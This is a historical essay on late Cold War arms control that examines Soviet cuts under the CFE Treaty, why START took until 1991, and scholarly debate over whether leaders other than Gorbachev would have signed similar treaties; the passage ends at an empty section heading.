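The Soviet cut would have been far larger without the earlier withdrawals. If the roughly 12,000 tanks that the army had reportedly disposed of or moved east had still been in Europe, Moscow would have declared almost 33,000 tanks and would have had to remove more than 19,000 of them.

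Soviet negotiators conceded less on aircraft. The Pact had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO and wanted to keep that lead. The Soviet side also wanted to exclude interceptors, arguing that they only defended Soviet airspace, while NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could deliver munitions. In the fall of 1990 Baker and Shevardnadze settled on a limit of 5,150 for any one country, which met the Soviet high command's minimum needs. The Soviet Union could keep another 400 land-based naval aircraft under a separate political declaration. It had declared 6,445 combat aircraft, so it had to give up about a fifth of them, a much smaller share than it gave up of its tanks.

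### What the revolutions did to the treaty

NATO and the Pact had designed these limits for two hostile alliances. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in late 1989, and by the signing Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Germany had arranged for Soviet troops to leave. The treaty still counted Polish and Hungarian tanks on the Soviet side, although Moscow could no longer expect those countries to fight for the Soviet Union.

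This turned equality into Soviet inferiority. The Soviet Union could keep 13,300 tanks in Europe against NATO's 20,000. If its former allies joined NATO with the other 6,700 tanks in the Eastern quota, it would be outnumbered two to one, roughly the advantage it had once held. The Eastern countries had to share their quota, so every tank Poland kept was one the Soviet Union could not have. They divided the quota in a separate agreement in Budapest on 3 November 1990, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library.

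The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) described the result as "codifying NATO superiority" and said that events had partly overtaken the treaty. Its limits had less and less effect on the size of armies, because NATO members were cutting mainly in response to the disappearance of the threat. Between July 1992 and November 1995, they reduced their holdings by 27,372 weapons, more than twice what the treaty had required when they signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

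Moscow still had reasons to sign. It was leaving Eastern Europe anyway, and the treaty at least limited NATO's forces and came with a German pledge to keep no more than 370,000 troops. But by late 1990 Gorbachev had much less to bargain with than when he accepted the tank limit.

### The army's answer

Governments exchanged detailed lists of their forces in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. American officials calculated that the Soviet list was 20,000 to 40,000 weapons short, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviets had moved much of the missing weaponry east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The number of Soviet sites open to inspection had also fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

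Moving equipment before the signing broke no rule, and Moscow had disclosed many of the transfers. Moiseyev described them at the Pentagon in early October, and Shevardnadze listed them in a letter to Baker. But the Soviet ambassador to the talks, Oleg Grinevsky, told colleagues in October to expect 1,600 sites. Either he was misleading them or the army had not kept him informed. The Senate committee attributed the withdrawals partly to Gorbachev's promises and Soviet agreements with the East Europeans, and partly to a wish to save weapons from destruction.

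The army's use of the navy was a much clearer evasion. It reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and gave more equipment to new coastal defense units, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. Together these units had 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Under this argument, any country could have escaped the limits by transferring its tanks to its navy. All the other signatories, including the East Europeans, rejected it. The army also claimed that 1,791 armored vehicles belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces were exempt because they were for internal security.

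Moscow gave way on 14 June 1991 and agreed to cut its forces in Europe by the number of ground weapons it had transferred to the navy. It would destroy or convert half that number inside the treaty area and withdraw the rest beyond the Urals, where it would eliminate an equal number. It also made a political pledge, which was not legally binding, to eliminate at least 14,500 of the weapons it had already moved east, including 6,000 tanks, and not to use the others as a strategic reserve.

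The generals therefore saved many weapons from destruction. American officials had once expected the treaty to make the Soviet Union destroy about 100,000, but the committee put the final requirement at about 23,000. The United States could avoid destroying any of its own by giving its surplus to allies.

This episode shows how much the balance of power in Moscow had changed since 1987, when officers protested about the Oka but obeyed. It also suggests that the General Staff would not have offered unequal cuts on its own.

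### Which explanation fits?

No frightening crisis preceded these cuts. The superpowers had signed the INF Treaty a year before Gorbachev's speech, and Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan. The cuts are therefore evidence against the view that leaders disarm only when a crisis has scared them.

The fear Gorbachev talked about most was other people's fear of Soviet troops. A defender of the crisis-fear explanation could reply that he constantly dreaded nuclear war, and that the war plans Legro describes made a tank offensive one of the likelier ways for it to start. That would have been a good reason to scrap tanks, but it does not appear in the records of the November and December meetings.

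American pressure helps explain the terms, because NATO had demanded a common ceiling since the 1970s. It does less to explain the speech, in which Gorbachev asked for nothing in return, even though American intelligence had just concluded that he would prefer to trade reductions.

Economic need explains the cuts in conventional forces much better than it explains the INF Treaty. It also explains why Gorbachev could not wait years for a treaty on those forces. Gelman argues that in 1988 Soviet leaders discovered how large the budget deficit had become and how politically dangerous the shortage of consumer goods was. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Gorbachev's Economic Programs* (1988) also described strong pressure for major military cuts. It added that Soviet arms factories already had most of the equipment they needed for weapons due in the early 1990s, so the country could move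 some investment to civilian industry without disarming.

The need to save money is a weaker explanation for which forces Gorbachev chose to cut. A government that only wanted to save money could have disbanded units at home and left its best divisions in Germany. Gorbachev withdrew tanks and river-crossing units because they looked most like preparations for an invasion. He had also begun to question the size of the army in May 1987, before the budget problem became acute.

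A Soviet leader could shrink the army even when the economy was not failing. Evangelista compares Gorbachev's cuts with the large ones that Khrushchev began in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet economy was growing quickly. The comparison is limited because Khrushchev expected nuclear missiles to replace many of his soldiers, while Gorbachev was giving up missiles too.

Gorbachev's political motives were partly self-interested. According to Gelman, the supporters of unilateral cuts hoped that Western voters would stop paying for large armies once they no longer felt threatened. Western governments worried that this would happen. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Italian officials told Nitze it would be hard to maintain military spending because the public felt less threatened.

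Gorbachev's economic and political motives are hard to separate, because he thought a less frightening Soviet Union would also be cheaper to run. The best evidence that conviction mattered is the decisions he made before the summer of 1989, when he could still have kept most of the army where it was. By November 1990, almost any Soviet leader would have had to bring it home.

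## Why was START not signed until 1991?

The START negotiations took nine years, although Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the treaty's main ceilings by the end of 1987. By comparison, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated the CFE Treaty in twenty months.

### What was settled and what was not

When Bush became president in January 1989, the negotiators had a joint draft about 400 pages long. That June, Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, sent him a summary, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (Scowcroft, 1989). It reported that the two sides had already accepted what became the main ceilings of the final treaty, and that Moscow had agreed to cut its heavy SS-18s from 308 to 154. Scowcroft's staff warned that the advertised 50 percent cut would really be 25 to 30 percent because the rules for counting bomber weapons were lenient.

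Four large disputes remained. The table gives each side's position around the end of 1988 and how each dispute was settled. Most of the information comes from *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review.

| Dispute | American position | Soviet position | Treaty of 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits, only a statement of plans | A cap of 1,000, nuclear and conventional together | Separate pledges to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones, with no inspections |
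| Cruise missiles on bombers | Count 10 per bomber | Count the most each bomber could carry | 10 per American bomber, 8 per Soviet bomber, up to a set number of bombers |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban them unless inspectors could count them reliably | Allow them, with up to 1,600 warheads | Up to 1,100 warheads |
| Missile defenses | No link to START | No START without assurances on the ABM Treaty | No link, but Moscow reserved the right to leave |

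The US Navy planned to put conventional cruise missiles on about 100 submarines and 90 surface ships. American officials insisted that inspectors could not tell the missiles from nuclear ones, so Moscow wanted to limit both kinds. Gorbachev warned Reagan in December 1987 that without a solution "there won't be a treaty," but Reagan's officials decided to "hang tough."

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to count the cruise missiles on bombers. A B-52 could carry 20. The Soviet method counted all 20 towards the limit of 6,000 warheads for each side, while the American method counted only 10. A fleet of 100 B-52s would therefore count as 2,000 warheads by the Soviet method but 1,000 by the American one, which would let the United States deploy 1,000 more warheads on ballistic missiles.

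The American position on mobile missiles was contradictory. Washington wanted to ban them because it could not count them reliably, and officials admitted privately that it could not target them either. But Reagan planned to put the large MX missile on trains and to build a small road-mobile missile, nicknamed Midgetman. Nitze warned him that nobody would take both policies seriously. Moscow wanted mobile missiles because they were more likely than missiles in silos to survive an American attack.

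Blanton, in *U.S. Policy and the Revolutions of 1989*, blames the lack of progress in 1988 mainly on Bush, who was running for president and did not want a negotiation that might upset conservatives. Matlock, by then ambassador in Moscow, also thought a treaty had been possible that year. This was probably too optimistic, because the Soviets still insisted on limits to sea-launched missiles and assurances about missile defense.

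### The review of 1989

On 15 February 1989 Bush ordered a review of American policy toward the Soviet Union. In the order, the White House's *Comprehensive Review of US-Soviet Relations* (1989), he noted that Gorbachev said he wanted to change decades-old premises of Soviet policy, and asked, "Should we take this seriously?" He also wanted to know whether the effort would outlast Gorbachev and whether helping Gorbachev was in the American interest. Bush thought a new era might be opening, but also that the Soviet challenge might be "even greater than before." He gave officials a month for the review. In the White House's *Review of United States Arms Control Policies* (1989), he also told them to reexamine American negotiating positions before talks resumed.

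Scowcroft distrusted Gorbachev's aims, believing that he wanted to revive the Soviet system so it could compete better with the West. In a memoir that Blanton quotes, Scowcroft called him "potentially more dangerous than his predecessors," each of whom had eventually done something aggressive enough to end Western wishful thinking.

Others doubted that Gorbachev would last. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, guessed on television that he would ultimately fail. The Director of Central Intelligence had reported in December 1988 that Gorbachev's economic programs might not survive, and that his need for calm abroad gave Washington "considerable leverage" over arms control. Anyone who believed that had a reason to wait for better terms. By April 1989 intelligence analysts disagreed so much that they included two views in one estimate. Some thought Gorbachev only wanted a breathing space,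 while others thought he was redefining Soviet interests.

Bush also had reasons for delay that had little to do with Gorbachev. He and his advisers rejected Reagan's goal of abolishing nuclear weapons because they thought the weapons kept the peace while the Soviet army remained in central Europe. Conservatives such as Holmes (1989, *In Nuclear Arms Talks, Go Slow on START*) were urging him not to hurry. According to a State Department official of the time, he also wanted to distinguish himself from Reagan. Davis (1989, *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff*) told a colleague that officials were looking for chances "to put a Bush imprint on START."

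Officials left over from the Reagan administration wrote a vague first paper for the review, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, and Scowcroft had his own staff start again. Bush announced the result in a speech in Texas on 12 May. He said it was time to move "beyond containment" and bring the Soviet Union into the community of nations, provided that it reduced its forces, tore down the Iron Curtain and met several other conditions. He did not sign the formal directive until 22 September, the date on Teaching American History's *United States Relations with the Soviet Union* (1989). On START, his staff proposed talking more about stability and less about deep reductions, but kept the ceilings they had inherited.

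Soviet leaders had feared such a delay before Bush took office. On 26 December 1988 Yakovlev told Matlock that Gorbachev wanted progress "without long pauses." Matlock replied that the new president's positions would not be ready by mid-February. At the Politburo meeting that began the next day, Gorbachev said they could not allow Bush "to take a protracted time out," according to *Cold War Endgame* (Wohlforth 2002). Cheney's prediction then fed suspicions that Washington wanted Gorbachev to "stew in his own juices." Chernyaev later titled his chapter on the period "The Lost Year."

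### Was the caution prudent?

Wilson, the State Department historian, is sympathetic to Bush in *George Bush and the Spring of 1989* (2014), a book excerpt published in The National Interest. He notes that American intelligence could not tell Bush what Gorbachev intended, and that Bush faced a Democratic Congress still angry about his election campaign. Robert Zoellick, one of Baker's closest aides, recalled, "we could not be sure that the Cold War was in fact ending!" Wilson also thinks Bush would have disappointed Gorbachev that spring whatever he did, because he gave up Reagan's goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. The muddle over mobile missiles strengthens this defense, since Washington could hardly finish a treaty before deciding whether it wanted such missiles.

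Blanton thinks Scowcroft misread Gorbachev almost entirely. He argues that Moscow was ready for large cuts right away, and that Gorbachev's power to deliver them declined throughout 1989, so the chance never returned. In his view, Bush's advisers were so worried about Gorbachev's popularity in Europe that they overlooked how much his concessions improved American security.

Blanton's criticism is weaker for START than for other weapons. The talks resumed on 21 June, so the pause accounts for only five of the thirty months between Bush's inauguration and the signing. Moscow was still demanding assurances on missile defense that Washington would not give. In another memorandum that June, Scowcroft (1989) passed on a staff paper suggesting that Soviet negotiators were stalling too, hoping a new president or Congress would cut back SDI.

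His criticism is stronger for short-range nuclear weapons. When Baker visited Moscow in May 1989, Gorbachev offered to negotiate their removal, the "third zero" he had wanted since 1987. The Americans assumed he was trying to divide NATO. Soviet officials still denied this at a 1996 conference whose transcript Wohlforth edited. In 1991, Bush decided to withdraw such weapons unilaterally.

Doubts about Gorbachev's political survival were also a poor reason to wait. If a hard-liner might soon replace him, Washington had good reason to get his signature first.

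### From Wyoming to Moscow

In September 1989 Shevardnadze brought Bush a nine-page letter from Gorbachev. American officials thought it contained an important change on missile defense but complained of "elliptical language," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze Gives Bush New Arms Proposals*. Baker then took Shevardnadze to Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and asked him directly whether Moscow had dropped the link between START and missile defense. Shevardnadze said it had, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported. He also agreed to take sea-launched cruise missiles out of the START limits.

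By the end of the weekend, the two delegations disagreed about what Moscow had conceded. Shevardnadze insisted that the Soviet Union could still leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession* observed that this condition, if real, made the concession much less important. But the condition no longer stopped the two sides from finishing START.

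Gorbachev received nothing in return. He had proposed talks on which SDI tests the ABM Treaty allowed, but Washington refused. But in the short run he gave up less than it seemed. By then the leading SDI project was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small interceptors in orbit. The June papers Scowcroft sent to Bush show that officials expected to keep its tests within the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty until mid-1992.

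Bush and Gorbachev did not hold their first summit until December 1989, at Malta, where they aimed to finish START by June 1990. Some of Bush's own arms control advisers expected it to take at least another year and a half, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Bush Should Move Full Speed on Conventional Arms Limits, Slow on Nuclear*. As they expected, the treaty took longer than planned and was signed in July 1991.

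Congress put pressure on Bush as well. In February 1990 Nunn and John Warner, a Republican senator, told him that Congress would not support the mobile missiles, large numbers of B-2 stealth bombers or steady funding for SDI without an arms control breakthrough. According to the Office of the Historian, this led Bush to propose in March that START ban mobile missiles with multiple warheads, and that a later treaty ban all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. American leaders therefore also had budget worries, though much milder ones than Gorbachev's.

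According to the State Department, Shevardnadze told Baker before the Washington summit of June 1990 that the main elements of START would be ready in time, and suggested recording them in a joint document. The two presidents also committed to a further round of reductions. But the negotiators took another fourteen months to finish the treaty.

American demands caused some of this last delay. Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator, worried in October 1990 that Washington would ask Moscow to agree explicitly to weapons tests in orbit. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* (1990), he called this "reverse linkage", because the United States would now be making START depend on missile defense. That month Baker also told Shevardnadze that START could not limit American conventional weapons, citing Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

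The Soviet army caused some of the delay too, by trying to exempt its naval units from the CFE Treaty. Bush turned to finishing START once that dispute was nearly over. When his advisers met on 6 June 1991, three stubborn issues remained, as Scowcroft (1991), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, explained:

- **Downloading:** whether a country could remove warheads from a missile and have it count for fewer, since it might put them back in a crisis.
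- **New types:** how much a missile had to differ from an older one to count as new.
- **Data denial:** how far a country could conceal the signals its missiles transmitted during test flights.

Scowcroft thought simply insisting on the American positions would be self-defeating. He proposed compromising on new types and data denial but not on downloading. He also proposed writing directly to Gorbachev to get him to overrule his hard-liners. Bush would also make a summit depend on finishing the treaty. Gorbachev badly wanted the summit and hoped the leading industrial democracies would offer him aid when they met in London that July.

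Washington was also in a hurry by then, because early in 1991 officials had begun to worry that Gorbachev would lose power before he could sign. In 1989, doubts about his future had been a reason to wait. The negotiators finished on 29 July, two days before the signing. Hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev less than three weeks after the signing.

### Did START secure an American advantage?

*Negotiating Primacy* presents START as an American victory in a long competition rather than a compromise. Its central concept is "strategic stability", a term that both governments used to justify their proposals. The American theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had worked out the idea in 1961, arguing that neither side should be able to gain by striking first, so each needed weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate. By that standard, an accurate American missile aimed at Soviet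 silos was as much of a problem as an accurate Soviet missile aimed at American silos.

American officials applied the standard selectively. They estimated that in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24 percent on land and half on submarines, which are hard to find. Reagan's officials described the Soviet heavy missiles as uniquely destabilizing and said much less about the growing accuracy of American submarine missiles. Admiral Crowe stated the purpose frankly to Reagan: "We want to affect their force structure."

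The final terms mostly fit this account. START halved the SS-18 force but let the United States deploy its new Trident II submarine missile, which was accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. The first 150 American bombers armed with cruise missiles could carry 3,000 of them, but the treaty counted these as 1,500 warheads. Moscow received a similar allowance, but Soviet analysts did not expect their country to be able to use all of it. They calculated that the United States could deploy about 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380. American officials expected a wider gap, with up to 9,500 American warheads against roughly 7,000 Soviet ones. The two sides made nearly equal percentage cuts, which makes START look more even than it was.

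Moscow's one clear success was keeping its mobile missiles, but it had to base them in areas of only 5 square kilometers and give notice before dispersing them, which made them easier to find.

Gorbachev knew the bargain was uneven and complained to Baker that "American concessions are just sunflower seeds." But he no longer cared about matching the Americans weapon for weapon, and had told the Politburo in May 1987 that if they started counting rifles, they could forget about building socialism. Some Soviet officials had practical reasons to agree with him. Foreign Ministry experts considered the silo-based missiles too vulnerable to rely on, and the air force liked generous rules for bombers because it hoped to get more bombers.

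*Negotiating Primacy* is persuasive about the terms but probably gives the language of stability too much credit for them. That language helped Reagan win over Congress and the allies after the protests of the early 1980s, but it is less clear that it moved Gorbachev. His indifference to the exact balance, and later his need for money, explain his concessions well enough. The SS-18 was also a sensible target by Schelling and Halperin's own standard, because it threatened American silos and was vulnerable in its own. Washington also turned out not to need one of the advantages it had defended for years, since Bush took nuclear cruise missiles off American ships and submarines two months after signing START.

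### What did Washington have to believe?

In *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, the American political scientist Mark Haas (2007) studied what convinced American leaders that the Cold War was ending. He compared when the most important decision makers under Reagan and Bush changed their minds about the Soviet threat with when Soviet power, foreign policy, and domestic ideology and institutions changed. These leaders should have felt less threatened as the Soviet Union weakened if they were responding mainly to its power, or after its big concessions if they were responding to its behavior abroad.

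Haas found that American leaders' beliefs followed Soviet domestic change most closely. They concluded that the Cold War was ending once they believed that Gorbachev was committed to core liberal values and that liberal institutions would probably protect those values.

The events of early 1989 support him. Gorbachev's troop cuts of December 1988 were a large change in foreign policy that required sacrifice, yet Scowcroft said on television the next month that the Cold War was not over. Bush's order for the review mentioned encouraging the "institutionalization of greater pluralism" in the Soviet Union. Matlock cabled from Moscow that no long-term goal mattered more than a Soviet political system with real constraints on using force abroad.

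Derek Chollet and James Goldgeier offer a rival explanation in Wohlforth's book. They also used American officials' memoirs, but concluded that trust built in face-to-face meetings best explains why Bush's team gradually accepted Gorbachev, a process they think ended only at Malta. Their account more easily explains why Reagan and Bush disagreed in mid-1988, when both were looking at the same Soviet institutions. Reagan, who had met Gorbachev repeatedly, said in Moscow that the evil empire belonged to another era, while Bush told reporters that the Cold War wasn't over. But Soviet politics, Eastern Europe and how well the leaders knew each other all changed in 1989, so timing alone can't separate these causes very well.

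Haas also finds that once American leaders were convinced, they mainly tried to reassure Moscow rather than exploit its weakness. START fits this finding only partly, because Washington made concessions on mobile missiles and some of the last details but kept nearly every advantage that *Negotiating Primacy* describes.

The delay shows that Soviet willingness was not enough to produce agreements while Washington doubted it. Gorbachev had accepted most of the American ceilings by 1987, but in 1989 Bush's advisers still treated some of his best offers as propaganda. American trust was not enough either. Reagan trusted Gorbachev in 1988 but could not finish the treaty, and Bush, who trusted him by the Malta summit, needed another twenty months because the two sides still had to agree on details such as how many cruise missiles to count on a B-52.

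## Would the treaties have come, and lasted, under other leaders?

In 1989 Bush's advisers worried about what Soviet policy would become if Gorbachev lost power. Scholars have since asked what that policy would have been if he had never led the country. If almost any Soviet leader would have signed similar treaties, Gorbachev's convictions do little to explain them.

### The case that decline left little choice

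Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the old foreign policy was becoming so expensive by the mid-1980s that Moscow would probably have scaled back its commitments, which they call "retrenchment", whoever was in charge. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain had lagged Germany by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, and had responded by reducing its commitments and seeking better relations with its rivals.

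In their view, the Soviet Union was worse placed than Britain because a challenger has to find another role once it stops catching up, whereas a leading power can decline for decades and still lead. Even by a generous CIA estimate, Soviet output had never exceeded 57 percent of America's.

They also make a more original argument about Western companies, which from the late 1970s increasingly shared the cost of developing technology and spread their production across many countries. By one count, such partnerships in information technology and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. The Soviet bloc took no part. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States nearly 8.7 million. Spending more at home would not have closed the gap, and Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union because they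 saw the country as a threat. A leader who wanted better electronics, for tanks or televisions, therefore had a reason to calm the rivalry first.

Brooks and Wohlforth find that many officials who rejected Gorbachev's ideas accepted his diagnosis. This counts against the ideas having been decisive, since officials who rejected them should then have wanted a very different policy. Yazov, who joined the coup against Gorbachev, later said that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose the NATO states. Igor Belousov, who ran the government's commission on the arms industry, told the Big Five that "we need START like we need bread and water." Before Reykjavik, Ligachev and Ryzhkov argued for larger concessions on intermediate-range missiles. According to Shultz's memoir, Akhromeyev told him in December 1987 that the Soviet Union was in trouble, and "that is why we made such a lopsided deal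 on INF."

Akhromeyev's remark is the most useful of these for explaining the INF Treaty, because he made it the same month Gorbachev signed. But he was talking to an American whose goodwill he wanted, and he had opposed one of the most lopsided parts of the deal. Belousov took his post only in 1988, so his remark doesn't help explain why Moscow accepted the treaty.

### The case that reformers chose

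English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that Brooks and Wohlforth had neglected non-economic causes. In a revised version for *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, a book edited by Goertz and Levy (2005), he writes that their argument treats Gorbachev like a streetcar, as if another would soon have arrived had he not come along. English agrees that decline made some change necessary, but thinks it left several policies possible.

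English distrusts the hard-liners' later testimony. After the coup failed, some of them faced trial for treason and had good reason to play down their opposition to reform. Later, when Russians asked why they had let Gorbachev give so much away, it helped to say that the economy had left no choice. English points out that at the time they had resisted the test moratorium, the Stockholm agreement on inspections, the INF Treaty and the troop cuts of 1988.

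English also thinks that Gorbachev's own warnings about the economy are weaker evidence than they look, because he needed to persuade men like Ligachev, and economic necessity worked better for that than mutual security.

The reply is strongest on timing. The worst economic trouble came after the INF Treaty, and English blames part of it on Gorbachev, whose anti-alcohol campaign reduced state revenue and whose changes to central planning disrupted production. By Brooks and Wohlforth's own figures, the budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 8.8 percent in 1988 and 14 percent in 1990. A more cautious leader might have avoided some of this trouble and some of the resulting pressure to cut the army.

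English takes an example of another possible policy from General Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff. Gareev said that he and Marshal Ogarkov had wanted to end expensive commitments in the Third World, stay out of wars like Afghanistan, and stop copying every American weapon. He claimed that the Soviet Union could have sustained the arms race with those savings.

### Evidence or explanation?

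In their rejoinder, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) point out that English quoted only part of Gareev's plan. Gareev also wanted to shrink the armed forces, reduce the Soviet presence in Eastern Europe and stop building aircraft carriers. These changes would have looked like a major retreat if Brezhnev had ordered them. Gareev wanted a crash program in military electronics too, on the scale of the hydrogen bomb project, although Gorbachev said the military already took 80 percent of Soviet spending on science.

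Brooks and Wohlforth are right that Gareev's plan was a form of retrenchment, but it did not depend on a treaty. It would have produced a smaller and better-equipped Soviet army, with no foreign inspectors and no reason to give up more than the Americans did. The plan therefore supports Brooks and Wohlforth's view that retreat was likely, but also English's view that Soviet leaders had a range of policies to choose from.

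English disagrees with Brooks and Wohlforth partly over evidence, including whether to believe the hard-liners and when Soviet policy became radical. English's case about the hard-liners is stronger on arms control, because records from the time show officers fighting particular concessions. Brooks and Wohlforth have the better case on the army, since Ligachev told the Politburo in 1988 that the country needed disarmament "most of all." Brooks and Wohlforth also stress that the most dramatic changes came after 1987. This is true of conventional forces, but Gorbachev made the main INF concessions in 1986 and 1987.

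The rest of the dispute is about what an explanation should show. English shows that economic decline was not sufficient to produce the outcome. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that they never said it was, only that decline made retrenchment the most likely response. They object that English never estimates how likely the alternatives were.

They also want to explain something broader than he does. They write that explaining why Moscow gave up the Oka is different from explaining why it chose retrenchment. The distinction is fair, but it limits what their argument can show about the treaties, which consisted of decisions like the one on the Oka.

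Another Soviet leader could have been likely to cut back in some way but unlikely to agree to the INF Treaty as signed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of some cutback was 70 percent, and that a leader who cut back had an even chance of making each of four choices behind the treaty: ignoring British and French missiles, dropping the SDI condition, giving up the missiles in Asia, and including the shorter-range ones. If the choices were independent, the chance of getting the actual treaty would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4 percent. The chance would in fact be higher, because a leader willing to make one of these choices was more likely to make the others.

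More documents may not end the argument. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Kramer doubts that even fully open archives could prove either side right in the wider dispute over ideology and power. Wohlforth, in reply, agrees that new evidence never settles such debates by itself.

### How to judge a world without Gorbachev

As Goertz and Levy point out, calling a cause such as Gorbachev necessary implies a claim about what would have happened without it. Such claims are guesses, but some are much better than others. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, edited by Tetlock and Belkin (1996), includes an essay by the political scientist George Breslauer on how Western scholars of Soviet politics have used such claims.

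A good counterfactual changes as little as possible. It is easier to imagine that Andropov survived his kidney disease for a few more years, or that a few Politburo members backed someone other than Gorbachev in March 1985, than that the Soviet economy suddenly grew as fast as Japan's.

A counterfactual without Gorbachev also has to be consistent. Removing him means removing what he caused, including Reagan's trust in him, part of the budget crisis and probably the peaceful revolutions of 1989. The Pershing IIs, SDI, the faulty reactor design at Chernobyl and nuclear weapons all stay. Brooks and Wohlforth mention nuclear weapons only in passing, as a margin of safety that made retreat easier to accept. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, thinks the nuclear revolution has to be central to any explanation. It certainly matters for cuts to the army, because nuclear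 weapons would have let any Soviet leader give up thousands of tanks without inviting an invasion.

Finally, a counterfactual should have implications that evidence can contradict. If decline was pushing every Soviet leader toward these treaties, Gorbachev's predecessors should have been moving toward the same terms, even if slowly.

### If Andropov had lived

Andropov was 69 when he died in February 1984. He had some qualities of a reformer. He promoted Gorbachev, and future new thinkers such as Arbatov and Shakhnazarov had worked for him as consultants in the 1960s, before he ran the KGB. A KGB veteran recalled him saying in 1980, when the Politburo was deciding whether to invade Poland, that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted." Brooks and Wohlforth credit him, along with Brezhnev and Chernenko, with holding down the growth of military spending.

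His record on missiles is less promising. In December 1982 he offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to 162, the number of British and French missiles, if NATO deployed no new missiles. In the autumn of 1983 he lowered the figure to about 140. He would accept a smaller Soviet force only if it faced no new American missiles, and his negotiators walked out when those missiles arrived.

If Andropov had returned to the talks, as Chernenko did, a treaty with equal ceilings would have been within reach. Reagan had offered an interim deal of that kind in March 1983, and the Soviet experts who prepared for Reykjavik wanted to keep 100 warheads in Europe. To eliminate the missiles altogether, Andropov would have had to overrule those experts. He had run the KGB for 15 years and would have found it hard to let Americans inspect Soviet bases.

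A strategic treaty would have been more natural for Andropov. Brezhnev had signed two, and START required roughly equal percentage cuts from both sides. The main obstacle was SDI, which Congress was already restraining. A CFE Treaty is much harder to imagine. Andropov might have sent some troops home to save money, but he could have done that without accepting NATO's ceilings.

In *Mikhail S. Gorbachev*, Breslauer suggests that Andropov and others promoted Gorbachev as someone who could improve the system from within, and that Andropov probably would not have approved of what Gorbachev did with it.

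### Romanov, Grishin or Gromyko

When Chernenko died in March 1985, the Politburo had alternatives to Gorbachev. Grigory Romanov, 62, supervised the arms industry for the Central Committee. Viktor Grishin, 70, had run the Moscow party organization since 1967. Gromyko, 75, nominated Gorbachev but had enough standing to serve as general secretary himself for a while.

Romanov might have favored opening the economy to get Western technology, even though his career in heavy industry and weapons makes him look like the worst prospect for disarmament. Ryzhkov and Zaikov had similar careers, and both favored it. But Romanov would have had little reason to replace Sokolov or bring in Yakovlev and Chernyaev, and without those changes the General Staff would have kept control of the details of arms control.

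Grishin had little experience of foreign policy and would probably have left it to Gromyko and the generals. The best guide to Soviet policy under him is therefore 1984, when they were largely in charge and conceded almost nothing.

Gromyko's record is mixed. In February 1987 he formally proposed dropping the SDI condition, and in 1988 he spoke for unilateral cuts. In private, according to English, he complained that Gorbachev and his friends were mindlessly destroying the state's security. He seems to have gone along with a leader who had already made up his mind. Under Chernenko, when he had more control over policy, he agreed to talks but offered no large concessions. He died in July 1989, so choosing him as leader would probably only have delayed the choice of a younger one, who might still have been Gorbachev.

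The table gives rough estimates for each man, assuming that Reagan and Bush remained in the White House.

| Soviet leader | INF Treaty | START | CFE Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andropov, living to about 1990 | Equal ceilings about as likely as not, a complete ban unlikely | Fairly likely, with smaller cuts | Unlikely |
| Romanov | Ceilings possible, a ban very unlikely | Possible once SDI faded | Very unlikely |
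| Grishin | Unlikely in any form | Possible, but slow | Very unlikely |
| Gromyko | Ceilings possible, a ban unlikely | An outline possible before his death | Very unlikely |

START depended least on Gorbachev, because it continued a kind of bargaining that earlier leaders had accepted. The CFE Treaty depended on him most, even though economic need explains it better than it explains the other two treaties. Economic need could have led another leader to disband divisions, but it gave him no reason to accept unequal limits and foreign inspections. This conclusion is less certain for the late 1990s, because another decade of stagnation might have persuaded any leader to accept such terms.

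Breslauer and Richard Ned Lebow published a thought experiment of this kind in 2004. English calls it excellent and says its conclusions resemble his own view that a different general secretary with a more traditional team might have taken a different course. Breslauer writes in his later essay that the Soviet leadership would not have adopted such radical policies without Gorbachev. He isn't a neutral judge, since he calls Gorbachev one of his political heroes. But he concedes part of Brooks and Wohlforth's case, that most Soviet leaders knew things could not go on as before.

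The Politburo does not seem to have been looking for someone like Gorbachev. Gaidar Aliev, one of the members who chose him, said that "he didn't turn out to be the man we'd voted for."

### A different American president

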